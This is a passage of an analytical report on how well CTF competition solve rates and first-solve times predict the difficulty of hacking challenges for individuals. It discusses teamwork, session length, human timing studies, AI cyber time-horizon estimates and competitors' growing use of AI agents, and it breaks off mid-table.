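Labels are most useful for a first sort of challenges from one platform and one category. Suppose that medium challenges are on average 1 logit harder than easy ones, and that difficulty within each level has a standard deviation of 1 logit. A randomly chosen medium challenge would then be harder than a randomly chosen easy one about 76 per cent of the time. A researcher could use the labels to list candidates, but should expect about one in four pairs of easy and medium challenges to be in the wrong order.

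A trial with about 100 people in each arm can still work despite this much variation within a level. If the average medium challenge had a control solve rate of 37 per cent, about 90 per cent of medium challenges would be in the suitable range of 10 to 75 per cent. But the researcher can't tell the average from the label, and if the participants were 1.5 logits weaker than assumed, only about 56 per cent of the challenges would be in that range. To predict a solve rate, the researcher needs to know how often other people solved challenges with the same label on the same platform, and how those people's ability compares with the participants'.

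## From competing teams to one person in a laboratory

If competitors and experiment participants differed only in skill, a researcher could correct for this by lowering every prediction by the same amount, such as 1.5 logits. But competitors also have teammates, prepared computers, a choice of challenges and often several days. A participant in an experiment usually works alone on an unfamiliar computer, with an assigned task and a fixed time limit. Most of these differences make a challenge harder in the laboratory than its competition record suggests, but some make it easier, and the size of their effects varies between challenges.

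### What teammates add

For *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2021), Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues interviewed 17 members of the top five teams in picoCTF 2019, a two-week competition with 124 problems. The teams mostly divided the problems by category, with a specialist in charge of each, and recruited people to fill gaps in expertise.

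A participant in an experiment gets the assigned challenge whether or not it suits them. If specialists solve a cryptography challenge 60 per cent of the time and other players 20 per cent, teams that give it to their specialist will have a solve rate of 60 per cent. If a quarter of the experiment's participants are cryptography specialists, the solve rate across all participants will be 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20, or 30 per cent. The gap between the two rates is about 1.25 logits, even if the participants are as skilled overall as the competitors. The gap disappears if the researcher recruits only cryptography specialists.

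Teammates also help people who get stuck. In the teams that Cuevas and colleagues interviewed, a specialist would first ask someone with a secondary interest in the category, and then the rest of the team. One team had no reverse-engineering specialist, so its members worked on reverse-engineering problems together. The interviews do not show how many solves depended on such help, but a lone participant would not have it.

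A team also has several chances to solve a challenge when several members work on it. If three people each have a 30 per cent chance of solving it and work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent, which is 1.5 logits higher than for one person. The real advantage could be smaller, because members who learned from the same tutorials may all miss the same flaw, or larger, because members can combine partial ideas.

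The closest measurement comes from *An Analysis of Design Process and Performance in Distributed Data Science Teams*, in which Maier, DeFranco and McComb studied 127 contests on Kaggle, a site that runs data-science competitions. They compared real teams with simulated ones, made by drawing individual competitors at random and keeping the best score among them. On average, the simulated teams scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than real teams of the same size. Members of real teams also made about 7 per cent fewer submissions each than people competing alone, perhaps because some left the work to others.

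But the scores of real teams varied more, and the best real teams outscored the best simulated ones. A real team of six had about a 1.5 per cent chance of winning a contest with 653 entrants, ten times what luck alone would give. If CTF teams are similar, the calculation for independent attempts overstates what teamwork adds for an ordinary team and understates it for a leading one. First-solve times come from the leading teams, so they would understate a challenge's difficulty for one person more than solve counts do.

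This evidence is indirect because a Kaggle team works on one problem and gets a score for the quality of its answer, while a CTF team divides its time among dozens of challenges that it either solves or fails. Maier and colleagues also had no measure of the competitors' experience, so differences in who joins a team may explain some of the results.

Many teams in large public events are very small. picoCTF 2019 had just over 90,000 participants in 46,052 registered teams, and Cyber Apocalypse 2025 had 18,369 players in 8,129 teams, so both averaged about two people per team. The top five picoCTF teams averaged five people. A solve count mostly from ordinary teams may therefore need little correction for teamwork, while a first-solve time from the same event may need a large one.

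The official team size can also understate how many people are playing. Janse van Rensburg and Baker note that online events cannot easily enforce a size limit, and that DEF CON restricts how many players a team has in the room but lets others help remotely.

### Clock time and labour

If a team of one to four people solves a challenge in three hours and everyone works on it throughout, the solve takes between 3 and 12 person-hours. It takes less if they switch between tasks.

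Even a researcher who knew exactly how many person-hours a team worked on a challenge could not tell how long one person would take. Suppose that people working alone on a challenge have a median time of 6 hours, with a log standard deviation of 1. If four of them start together and work independently, the first typically finishes after 2.2 hours. By then the team has worked 8.8 person-hours on a challenge that the typical individual solves in 6, because the total includes three attempts that the first solve made unnecessary.

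The conversion works better when people can divide the work. Four people could each search a quarter of the files in Ledger, the archive challenge, and perhaps finish in a quarter of the time, but four people who don't know Turnstile's quirk would gain nothing by dividing up the login page. The same team time can therefore correspond to very different individual times for the two challenges.

Some events also record solves late. According to Janse van Rensburg and Baker, players at some in-person events can keep working overnight after the organisers switch off the submission system. A team that finds a flag at 11 p.m. might have to wait until 9 a.m. to submit it, which adds ten hours to the recorded time.

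### Skill, practice and tools

Competitors choose to enter, and the strongest teams also select their members. The teams that Cuevas and colleagues interviewed judged recruits by how many problems they had solved in earlier competitions, how hard those problems were and how quickly they solved them. An experiment that recruits from computer-science students in general would probably get weaker participants than the members of these teams. But a large public event also attracts many beginners, so an experiment that recruits security professionals could get participants stronger than the typical team.

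Practice at competitions gives an advantage that is partly separate from security knowledge. Someone who plays every weekend may recognise a type of puzzle at once and have a script ready for it. A professional who has never played may understand the flaw just as well but lose time working out what kind of answer the author wants. A practice session before the experiment could remove some of this disadvantage, though nobody appears to have measured how much.

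Competitors also work on their own computers, with tools they have installed and know how to use. An experiment usually supplies a standard machine so that everybody has the same software. A participant who has to find the settings in an unfamiliar program loses time that a competitor would not. But a machine with every necessary tool already working may help a beginner considerably, since installing them at home could take an evening.

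Problems with tools can add hours. Schachner attempted five competition challenges with an AI system that could operate hacking tools. On a binary-exploitation challenge called CorpoFeed, the system could not use the debugger properly, so she had to calculate a memory position by hand. She took 7 hours, longer than any of the 13 other people who reported a time for that challenge. She also had no experience with CTFs, so the debugger was probably not the only reason she took so long.

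### Prizes, free choice and time pressure

Competition prizes may give most players little reason to work harder than a participant in an experiment would. For idekCTF 2024, a 48-hour event with 1,070 teams, CTFtime (2024) lists a first prize of $1,500 and five one-year Hack The Box subscriptions. Five winners sharing the cash equally would get $300 each, and most teams had little chance of winning anything. Players interviewed by Cuevas and colleagues mentioned prizes as a motive, but also learning, entertainment, company and measuring their own ability.

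A flat fee is the same whether or not the participant finds the flag, so it gives no financial reason to persist with a frustrating task. But it may persuade people to stay who would have left a competition. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) paid each of its 41 participants a flat $10, but they were already in a live 24-hour competition, so the results cannot show how hard people work when the fee is their main reason for taking part.

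When teams choose which challenges to attempt, a challenge can look too easy because only the teams it suits try it, or too hard because capable teams skip it. Suppose an event has 100 active teams, each with a 60 per cent chance of solving a challenge if it tries. If 40 skip it for reasons unrelated to their ability, about 36 of the remaining 60 will solve it, so the solve rate among active teams will be about 36 per cent. Equally able people assigned to the challenge under the same conditions would solve it 60 per cent of the time. The competition solve rate therefore overstates the difficulty by about 1 logit.

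Competitors can also abandon a task whenever they like. A player who is stuck after an hour may do better to look for points elsewhere, even if two more hours would have been enough to find the flag. A participant assigned a single task can't switch and may keep working until the session ends. The competition's solve rate therefore underestimates the experiment's, unless participants stop trying and just wait for the session to end.

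Competition players can be under more or less time pressure than laboratory participants. Cyber Apocalypse 2025 set 62 challenges over about five days, so a lone player who attempted all of them without sleeping would have had less than two hours for each. A participant with four hours for one challenge has more time. But a competition player can also spend a whole weekend on one challenge that seems promising, while the participant must stop when the session ends.

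Pressure can also change how people work during the time they have. A first-solve bonus may help a team finish sooner by making it concentrate and skip unnecessary steps, but it may also make someone misread the source code and spend an hour on the wrong flaw. First-solve times come disproportionately from teams that benefited from rushing, because a team that lost time to a mistake is less likely to have come first. Researchers therefore cannot use those times to find out whether pressure helps most people.

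### The length of the session

The solve rate also depends on the time limit, as it did for Ledger. Suppose again that people working alone on a challenge have a median time of 6 hours and a log standard deviation of 1. The share who finish within t hours is

```
share finished = Φ(ln(t / 6) / 1)
```

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a value. For a two-hour session, ln(2/6) is −1.10, and about 14 per cent finish. For an eight-hour session, ln(8/6) is 0.29, and about 61 per cent finish. The odds of a solve are ten times as high in the longer session. The table shows how the effect of the limit depends on the variation between people.

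| Log standard deviation | Finished in 2 hours | Finished in 4 hours | Finished in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 21% | 72% |
| 1 | 14% | 34% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 39% | 58% |

The median individual time is 6 hours in every row, so knowing it exactly would not be enough to predict the solve rate in a two-hour session. An estimate of the median would be more useful for an eight-hour session, where the three predictions are much closer together.

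Lost time also matters more in short sessions. With a log standard deviation of 1, spending the first half-hour of a two-hour session getting the machine to work lowers a participant's chance of finishing from 14 to 8 per cent, which is below the suitable range of 10 to 75 per cent. In an eight-hour session, the same delay lowers it only from 61 to 59 per cent. The researcher therefore has to count only the time available for working on the task, excluding briefings, questionnaires, breaks and time spent on other tasks.

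Participants may be less productive for part of an eight-hour session because they get tired. Competitors in a weekend event can get even more tired, but they can also sleep or hand a challenge to a teammate. The model above ignores fatigue, so it may overestimate how much the last hours of a long session add.

The researcher's rules on internet access can make a task easier or harder than it was in the competition. Participants with access may find published write-ups of the challenge, while those without it lose the manuals and code examples that competitors relied on. Allowing documentation but forbidding searches for the challenge itself comes closer to the competitors' situation, but the researcher needs a way to enforce that rule.

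### Individual times from the Klagenfurt survey

The University of Klagenfurt study that included Schachner's own attempts also provides some of the few published times for individuals. Schachner and her co-author Jasmin Wachter surveyed 29 people who had tried challenges from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. The respondents rated their own skill and reported which of five challenges they had tried and solved, and how long they had spent on each.

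The table gives the average number of hours, with the number of people who reported a time in parentheses. The last column shows how long Schachner took with the AI system. She was new to CTFs but had about six years' experience operating computer systems.

| Challenge and label | Solved, all levels | Beginners | Intermediates | Experts | Schachner, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed, beginner | 16 of 18 | 3.0 (3) | 1.7 (7) | 0.6 (2) | 7 |
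| Cyber-Gateway, easy | 7 of 7 | None | 0.95 (6) | 0.1 (1) | 1 |
| Nokia, easy | 10 of 10 | 5.1 (2) | 1.7 (7) | 1.0 (1) | 1 |
| KDF_Dream, medium | 1 of 4 | None | 4.0 (3) | 1.0 (1) | 10, unsolved |
| 60-seconds-to-flag, hard | 2 of 4 | None | 7.7 (3) | None | 4 |

Beginners took about five times as long as experts on CorpoFeed and Nokia, the only challenges with times from both groups. But the samples are far too small to use that ratio for planning an experiment. The beginners' average and standard deviation on Nokia imply that one of the two took 15 minutes and the other took 10 hours, so a third beginner could have changed the average substantially.

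The study reports these figures as times to solution, but they include time spent by people who failed. The individual answers indicate that the expert who attempted KDF_Dream gave up after an hour. The study's table of solve rates lists that expert as having solved it, which conflicts with that answer and with the overall rate of one solve in four. The expert average of 1 hour, compared with 4 for intermediates, is therefore not evidence that experts solve the challenge faster.

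The figure for beginners on CorpoFeed has the same problem. Together, the published averages and individual answers imply that one beginner solved it in an hour and two failed after four hours each. The 3-hour average therefore combines one solve time with two failed attempts. The researcher should treat the two four-hour figures as censored times.

The sample also lacks some of the results a researcher most needs, because participants chose which challenges to try. No self-rated beginner reported trying Cyber-Gateway, KDF_Dream or 60-seconds-to-flag. The perfect solve rate on Cyber-Gateway came from six intermediates and one expert, so it gives no direct information about novices. The number of respondents also fell from 26 for CorpoFeed to 13 for each of the last two challenges, which makes the later results even less representative.

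The survey gives more useful evidence about how much individuals differ. All seven intermediates who reported a time for CorpoFeed solved it, in 6 minutes to 6 hours. The standard deviation of their log times is about 1.2, or about 0.8 without the 6-minute answer, which is doubtful because that person also reported 15 unsuccessful attempts. A value of 1 therefore seems a reasonable starting assumption for individuals with similar self-rated skill. A more mixed group would probably vary more.

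All the times are rough, because respondents were recalling a past competition and had not kept a log. The survey's organisers recruited volunteers through the competition's chat server, and people who had enjoyed the competition or done well may have been more willing to answer. Only 31 per cent of respondents had no experience of using AI in this kind of work, so some of the times may include help from AI.

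### Individuals under laboratory conditions

Laboratory studies can record what people do instead of asking them afterwards. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers. Each participant worked for two eight-hour days in a separate copy of a simulated company network with about 40 machines. They all started from the same computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux with hacking tools preinstalled.

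This setup removed teammates and differences in equipment, but the tasks were much less like CTF challenges. Participants had to explore the network, gain further access and steal valuable files, with new objectives every four hours. In two of the experiments, the researchers also planted misleading files and accounts to provoke errors of judgement. The paper describes the experiments and the released data but does not give completion times.

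Researchers could still use the data to answer some of the open questions. The data include keystrokes, commands and hourly reports, so a researcher could define a set of steps and measure when each person reached them. Comparing people's progress across the hours of the day in the second experiment, which had no planted distractions, might show whether they slow down as they tire. However, changes in the objectives would make the effect of tiredness hard to separate from changes in the difficulty of the work.

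Other studies show how short sessions limit what researchers can learn. *Battle Ground* (2023) recorded ten members of a university CTF team playing for 60 minutes each. The researchers classed players with up to one year's experience as beginners and those with more than three as advanced. Years of experience are easier to compare between studies than self-ratings, although someone can play for years without becoming good. The game was an attack-defence contest, so the results would not translate directly into solve rates for separate challenges.

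*Visual Feedback for Players of Multi-Level Capture the Flag Games* (2019) allowed about 90 minutes for a CTF game with several levels. Participants who had not finished by then had to use a "Skip level" button to end the game. Counting those skips as completions would make the later levels look much too easy. A logged attempt by someone who reached the last level with five minutes left also provides very little evidence about that level's difficulty.

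None of these studies gave the same challenges to both teams and individuals. A direct test would randomly assign players from one population to work alone or in teams on new challenges, with the same tools, pay and time limit. This would separate the effect of teamwork from the effects of skill and prizes. Yam (2016), in *Strategies used in capture-the-flag events contributing to team performance*, knew of no earlier formal study of how teams' strategies related to their results. Cuevas and colleagues have since used interviews to describe what leading teams do, but not to measure how many extra solves those practices produce.

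It also appears that no one has directly measured how solve rates for CTF challenges change with prizes, practice, time pressure, fatigue or a supplied machine. Launch logs can show that teams skipped a challenge, but not how many would have solved it if required to try. The adjustment sizes in the worked examples are therefore illustrations rather than corrections that a researcher can apply to any event.

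Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel. If half the active teams in an event solved a challenge, and the experiment differed only in lacking specialists, as in the first example, a shift of 1.25 logits would lower the solve rate to 22 per cent. If the experiment differed only in requiring everybody to attempt the task, the 1-logit shift in the skipping example would raise the rate to 73 per cent. With both differences, the rate would be about 44 per cent, close to the competition's 50 per cent. But that agreement would depend on the two errors being of similar size, and a different challenge from the same event might have only one of them.

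## How competition figures compare with timed experts and model results

Nobody has measured how much teamwork, prizes or free choice change a solve rate, so the best test of a competition figure is to compare it with times from another source. Researchers who study AI systems' hacking ability have collected such times to calculate a system's time horizon, which Petrov and Volkov calculated for the agents in Cyber Apocalypse 2025. Some used first-solve times as the human times, some hired security professionals, and one group inferred human times from the results of AI models.

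### First-solve times as task lengths

Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied METR's time-horizon method to 552 tasks from five collections. The shortest were terminal commands that take an expert about a second, and the longest was a Cybench challenge that the first successful team solved after 25 hours. Each AI model attempted each task once. For each model, Peters fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, then read off the human time at which the model had a 50% chance of success.

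Only Cybench came with records of human performance, so Peters used its first-solve times as task lengths, nearly all of them unchanged. He estimated most of the other times with help from a language model. For 150 easier or older CTF challenges, he used the Cybench times as reference points, so errors in those times could affect the estimates. He had hoped to collect submission times from competition websites, but most of the old sites were missing or inaccessible, and the researchers who compiled the collections did not reply.

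The best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of about 6 minutes, compared with the roughly one hour METR had found for software tasks. Peters suggested that the speed of elite teams might explain much of the gap. A commenter later objected that a first-solve time is the fastest in a group, not the time a typical expert would need. Peters agreed and added that the effect could be significant because he had anchored his other CTF estimates to the same times.

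The error could be large enough to explain the whole gap. If every human time were 10 times too short, the fitted curve would keep its shape, but the horizon would be too short by the same factor. In the lognormal model used earlier, the typical team takes 12 times as long as the first of 100 teams and 24 times as long as the first of 1,000. The real effect was probably smaller, because about two-thirds of the tasks were terminal commands whose times did not come from competitions. Peters also gives reasons hacking may be harder for the models than programming, such as exploits that fail after a single wrong step and give little feedback.

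A constant error of this kind would not change the estimated rate of progress, because a horizon doubles whether it grows from 3 to 6 minutes or from 30 to 60. Peters found a doubling time of about five months, and later studies that used professionals' times found similar rates. That agreement is therefore not evidence that first-solve times are the right length.

### Ten security professionals

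Peters and Jack Payne then set out to replace the weakest estimates. Peters later formed Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which published the larger study in 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The best models had a horizon of about three hours.

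The professionals seem to have done some of the tasks and estimated how long others would take. A recruitment notice from Lyptus Research, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered paid work providing time data on tasks matched to each person's skills. In a conference talk on the project, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks*, Miller (2026) describes human participants working through tasks of increasing length. A summary of the newsletter *Import AI 452* mentions completion transcripts and time estimates that the ten professionals calibrated. None of these accounts gives the number of tasks that someone completed while being timed.

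That number matters because estimates and timed attempts are subject to different errors. An expert who reads a challenge and its solution may, like the challenge's author, overlook the hours that people would spend on wrong ideas. A timed attempt includes those hours, but it comes from one person. If the natural logs of individuals' times have a standard deviation of 1, one attempt gives the typical time only to within a factor of 2.7 (one standard error), and four attempts to within a factor of 1.6. Four attempts at each of the 291 tasks would have required about 116 attempts from each of the ten professionals.

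Matching tasks to skills also makes the times closer to those of a competition team with a specialist in each category than to those of participants assigned challenges at random.

The unsigned summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives the shortest and longest human times in each collection. Three of the collections contain CTF challenges that Peters had also used.

| Collection | Human times in Peters's study | Human times in the Lyptus study |
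|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, from picoCTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF Bench, from student competitions | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

If the ranges are right, the shortest time on Cybench rose about nineteenfold while the longest fell by three-quarters, so no single multiplier could correct both. The lognormal model predicts a rise at the short end when one person's time replaces the fastest of several hundred teams' times. The fall at the long end is consistent with the suspicion that the 25-hour figure includes sleep and work on other challenges.

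But the two ranges may not cover the same challenges. The Lyptus study used 291 tasks from seven collections, while Peters used 552 from five, so Lyptus must have left out many of his. The first-solve times in Cybench are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so roughly two-fifths of them are below 37 minutes. Selection alone would explain the higher minimum only if Lyptus dropped all of those easy challenges. It could more easily explain the lower maximum, since only about a fifth of the first-solve times exceed 6.3 hours and a research team has good reason to avoid paying professionals for the longest tasks.

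Estimation could also have narrowed the range if the professionals were reluctant to give very short or very long times. The people who compiled InterCode-CTF solved its challenges in 3.5 minutes on average, less than the shortest time in the Lyptus study. Neither figure comes from a race among hundreds of teams, so the difference must have another cause, such as a different selection of challenges or a different definition of working on one.

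The Decoder reports that Lyptus has released all its data, so a researcher can divide the professional's time on each challenge by the first-solve time that Zhang and colleagues published. If that ratio were close to 10 for every challenge, first-solve times would rank the challenges correctly and could be corrected by a single factor. If it ranged from a quarter to 20, the ranking itself would be in doubt. The comparison should separate timed attempts from estimates, because Peters and Payne planned to reconcile a professional's estimates with first-solve times where those existed. If Lyptus did so, the estimates for Cybench are not independent of first-solve times, and agreement between the two would be weak evidence.

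### The AI Security Institute's mixture of timings and estimates

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks in its "narrow" suite, where the solver has to find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates of how long an expert would need, and it acknowledges that these could be too high or too low.

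There is least evidence for the longest tasks. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and AISI has few timed attempts at them, presumably because four attempts at an eight-hour task would take about four working days of an expert's time. But people probably vary most on long tasks, which have more places to get stuck, so these tasks most need several attempts.

AISI does not compare its times with competition records, so its results are not a test of first-solve times. A researcher could, however, use times like these to test expert estimates. The experts estimating the untimed tasks would also estimate tasks that other experts had been timed on, without seeing the results. Comparing the two would show whether the estimates run high or low, and the researcher could correct the estimates for the untimed tasks accordingly. The correction would be least reliable for tasks much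 longer than any in the comparison.

### Inferring human times from AI results

Liu and colleagues developed BRIDGE, a four-step method for predicting how long new tasks would take people without timing anyone on them.

1. Collect the successes and failures of many AI models on several sets of tasks, including Cybench and 170 tasks from METR's software study.
2. Fit the two-parameter item response model to the whole table, which gives each task a difficulty and each AI model an ability.
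3. Take the METR tasks, for which human times exist, and fit a straight line relating the logarithm of the human time to the difficulty.
4. Use that line to convert the difficulty of every other task into a predicted human time.

On the METR tasks, the line accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in log times (R² = 0.81). Each unit of difficulty multiplies the predicted time by 2.26, so a task three units harder than another should take people about 11.5 times as long.

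Liu and colleagues then compared the predictions for Cybench with its first-solve times. The R² was 0.45, and 92.3 per cent of the predictions fell between half and twice the first-solve time. Two simpler methods did worse. Predictions from the models' raw success rates were much too short. Two language models that estimated the times from task descriptions put the tasks in roughly the right order but overestimated the times.

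This is the most direct published comparison between first-solve times and a human time scale, but it uses little data. Cybench has 40 challenges, and the only counts out of 40 or fewer that round to 92.3 per cent are 12 of 13, 24 of 26 and 36 of 39. If the count was 12 of 13, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 64 to nearly 100 per cent.

An R² of 0.45 is also surprisingly low when 92.3 per cent of the predictions are within a factor of two. If the errors follow a normal distribution on the log scale, that percentage implies that they have a standard deviation of 0.39, and the R² then implies that the first-solve times themselves had a standard deviation of only about 0.53. Guessing the same mid-range time for every challenge would then have been within a factor of two for 81 per cent of them, so BRIDGE would have improved only modestly on a constant guess. Alternatively, the first-solve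 times may have varied widely, with one or two predictions badly wrong, which would lower the R² without much affecting the percentage.

If the R² of 0.45 is the square of an ordinary correlation, that correlation is 0.67. If log times are also normally distributed, BRIDGE's estimates would put about 73 per cent of pairs of challenges in the same order as their first-solve times. That is useful agreement between two imperfect measures, but about one pair in four would be in the opposite order.

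### The challenges that no model solved

The comparison leaves out the challenges that no model solved. Only nine models had results on Cybench, eight of them from OpenAI, and each attempt had at most 15 rounds. The excluded challenges probably include most of those with long first-solve times, which are the least reliable measure of working time. The good match therefore applies to the easier part of the benchmark.

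Excluding the unsolved challenges can also hide errors. If a challenge had a first-solve time of 5 minutes but no model solved it, BRIDGE would have implied a long human time, and the comparison would omit this clear disagreement. This probably happens in practice, because about a quarter of the challenges with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes were not solved in any unguided run in the original Cybench tests. The exclusion removes some agreement too, since a challenge that took the first team ten hours and that no model solved would have counted in BRIDGE's favour.

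A fairer test would keep these challenges and treat their predicted times as censored. Liu and colleagues estimate the best model's horizon at roughly two hours, so the prediction for a typical unsolved challenge would be "probably more than two hours". A first-solve time of ten hours would fit that prediction, while a time of five minutes would count as a miss.

Some failures may also have had little to do with how hard the challenge is for people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models may have refused some requests for security reasons. The 15-round limit would make a long but routine challenge such as Ledger look harder than it is.

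### Whose time BRIDGE predicts

Even if BRIDGE's predictions matched first-solve times perfectly, that would not show that a first-solve time equals one person's working time. BRIDGE's scale is based on METR's times for individuals who know the field but have not seen the task, so its predictions for Cybench should be how long such a person would need. The lognormal model estimates this to be at least 12 times as long as the first-solve time. Liu and colleagues treat agreement with first-solve times as success, but under that model it would mean that BRIDGE's predictions were far too short.

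Waiting and late starts could have lengthened the first-solve times until they matched an individual expert's working time by coincidence. That is less likely for the easiest challenges, which the first team probably opened at once. Or the AI models could be better at CTF challenges than at software tasks that take people equally long, perhaps because they were trained on write-ups. Peters thought it nearly certain that many of his challenges were in the models' training data. If the models are better at CTF challenges, BRIDGE would underestimate the human time and match the fastest team's time by coincidence. Liu and colleagues asked language models for an expert's time but judged the answers against the fastest team's, so the estimates that were "too long" may even have been closer to a typical expert's time.

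The link between the two time scales is also indirect. Of the nine models with Cybench results, only GPT-4o also had results on the METR tasks. The rest of the link depends on other benchmarks, mainly SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs that seven of the nine models had attempted. Linking the scales this way assumes that a model's ability to repair software carries over to hacking.

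The predicted times also depend on how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) or rounds the models were allowed. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task. When the researchers reran its failures with ten million, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. If Liu and colleagues had allowed more than 15 rounds on Cybench, the models would probably have solved more challenges, which would have lowered the estimated difficulties and shortened the predicted human times. The match to within a factor of two therefore depends partly on the limit they chose.

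Peters's results suggest otherwise. His best models succeeded half the time on hacking tasks of about 6 minutes, when models of that period managed software tasks of about an hour. By BRIDGE's reasoning, a challenge with a 6-minute first-solve time should take an individual about an hour, or ten times as long, but Liu and colleagues found ratios close to one. The studies do not strictly contradict each other, because Liu and colleagues used some newer models and left out the unsolved challenges, and Peters's horizon covers many tasks besides Cybench. But model results that can differ tenfold between two reasonable set-ups cannot establish how long a person needs.

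### Ranking and absolute times

Comparisons with AI models give moderate support for using first-solve times to rank challenges. Without guidance, models from 2024 solved only challenges with short first-solve times. BRIDGE's difficulty estimates, which are based on mostly newer models, correlate with the same times. A researcher can reasonably use first-solve times to separate challenges that took minutes from those that took many hours, but not to decide whether a challenge first solved after 40 minutes is harder than one first solved after 20.

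However, this evidence concerns what is hard for AI, and AISI warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. It will also be difficult to update this evidence with the leading models. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, as well as every Cybench challenge that Anthropic set it. Researchers cannot tell which tasks are harder from a model that never fails, so they would have to use older or smaller models, or severely restrict the leading ones.

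None of the comparisons supports treating a first-solve time as the time one person will need. The best evidence of how long a task takes comes from timing professionals who work alone, as was done for part of AISI's suite and apparently for part of the Lyptus study. If the ranges reported for Cybench cover roughly the same challenges, they suggest that very short first-solve times understate a professional's working time by a factor of ten or more.

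Even accurate times for professionals would not establish the control solve rate in an uplift experiment, because the control participants are novices. METR times skilled professionals in fields such as software engineering and machine learning, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. By contrast, Sperisen and colleagues note that even the technical participants in the RAND trial found its harder challenges very difficult.

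Suppose a professional typically needs one hour for a challenge, and novices have four. If novices typically take five times as long as professionals, with a log standard deviation of 1, about 41 per cent will finish. If they take ten times as long, 18 per cent will. If half of them also lack knowledge that the challenge requires and cannot learn it during the session, those figures fall to about 21 and 9 per cent. The professional's time is the same in all four cases, but the 9 per cent solve rate is below the suitable range of 10 to 75 per cent.

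## AI use by competitors, and tasks that are hard for people but easy with AI

A researcher who uses competition results to predict the control arm's solve rate assumes that the competitors worked without AI. That assumption is safe for an event held in 2021 but not for one held in 2026. If AI helped the teams, their results make a challenge look easier than it is for people without AI.

Suppose half the teams in a recent event solved a challenge, and AI had tripled every team's odds. Without AI, a quarter would have solved it. For participants 1.5 logits below the typical team, the researcher would predict a control solve rate of 18 per cent, but the true rate would be about 7 per cent, which is below the suitable range of 10 to 75 per cent.

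### Agents on the scoreboard

AI systems were already competing in 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), an Anthropic researcher entered Claude in picoCTF. He or she began by pasting the first challenge into the ordinary chat website, and Claude finished in the top 3 per cent.

A year later, some players considered an AI agent essential. In Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a player at the BSidesSF competition describes using AI to write a script that downloaded the challenges. The player then opened a separate window for each challenge and started Claude Code, an AI agent, with a one-line instruction to solve it. The subscription cost $100 a month. A scoreboard would not distinguish the resulting solves from any others.

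*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an opinion piece by an experienced competitor, argues that open competitions no longer measure human skill cleanly. Such accounts show that players use AI agents, but not how much this has changed solve records.

### The break in picoCTF's records

The best evidence of a change comes from *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), in which picoCTF's operators compared six years of their annual competition. The table shows the results of teams that finished 6th to 50th.

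| Year | Hard challenges these teams solved | Share that finished every challenge within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 18% |

Across the whole field, the solve rate on hard challenges rose from 5–7 per cent in earlier years to more than 18 per cent in 2026, so the odds of a solve roughly tripled (about 1.2 logits). The median first-solve time on hard challenges fell from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. Nearly half of active newcomers solved at least one hard challenge, compared with 20 to 26 per cent in most earlier years.

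Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause, although the platform did not record which tools people used. They reject three other explanations, some more convincingly than others. There is good reason to doubt that leaked flags were responsible, because leaks usually produce a late cluster of solves among weaker teams, and the fast solves of 2026 began as soon as the competition opened.

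Their argument that the challenges did not get easier is weaker, because it relies on their own judgement of difficulty. They report no results for any challenge that both earlier competitors and the 2026 competitors attempted.

They also fail to rule out an influx of talented newcomers. They argue that this would have raised everybody's performance, whereas returning competitors improved less than before. Of those whose second competition came before AI tools were widely available, 84 per cent improved their percentile rank, compared with 41 per cent of those who returned after 2023. But percentile rank is relative, so even if the returning competitors' skills had improved as usual, strong newcomers would have pushed them down. AI is still the most likely main cause, because the change was abrupt and came when agents were becoming able to solve such challenges alone.

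AI can distort first-solve times long before it noticeably changes solve counts. Suppose 1,000 teams attempt a challenge that takes the typical team 24 hours. In the lognormal model used earlier, the first solve comes after about an hour. If ten of the teams use AI agents that solve the challenge in 5 minutes, the first-solve time falls to 5 minutes, but the solve rate rises by at most one percentage point.

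Wrong submissions have also become harder to interpret. In 2026 some picoCTF participants reported that their agents had found made-up flags on outside websites and submitted them without anyone checking them first. A researcher who uses wrong submissions to identify teams that tried and failed would count these submissions as genuine attempts.

### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box separated AI-assisted teams from human-only teams at NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition in November 2025 with 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* covers the 120 AI-assisted and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge. People supervised the agents on the AI-assisted teams. 87 of the AI-assisted teams (72.5 per cent) and 441 of the human-only teams (46 per cent) solved at least one challenge.

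| Teams compared | AI-assisted solve rate, as a multiple of the human-only rate | AI-assisted speed, as a multiple of human-only speed |
|---|---|---|
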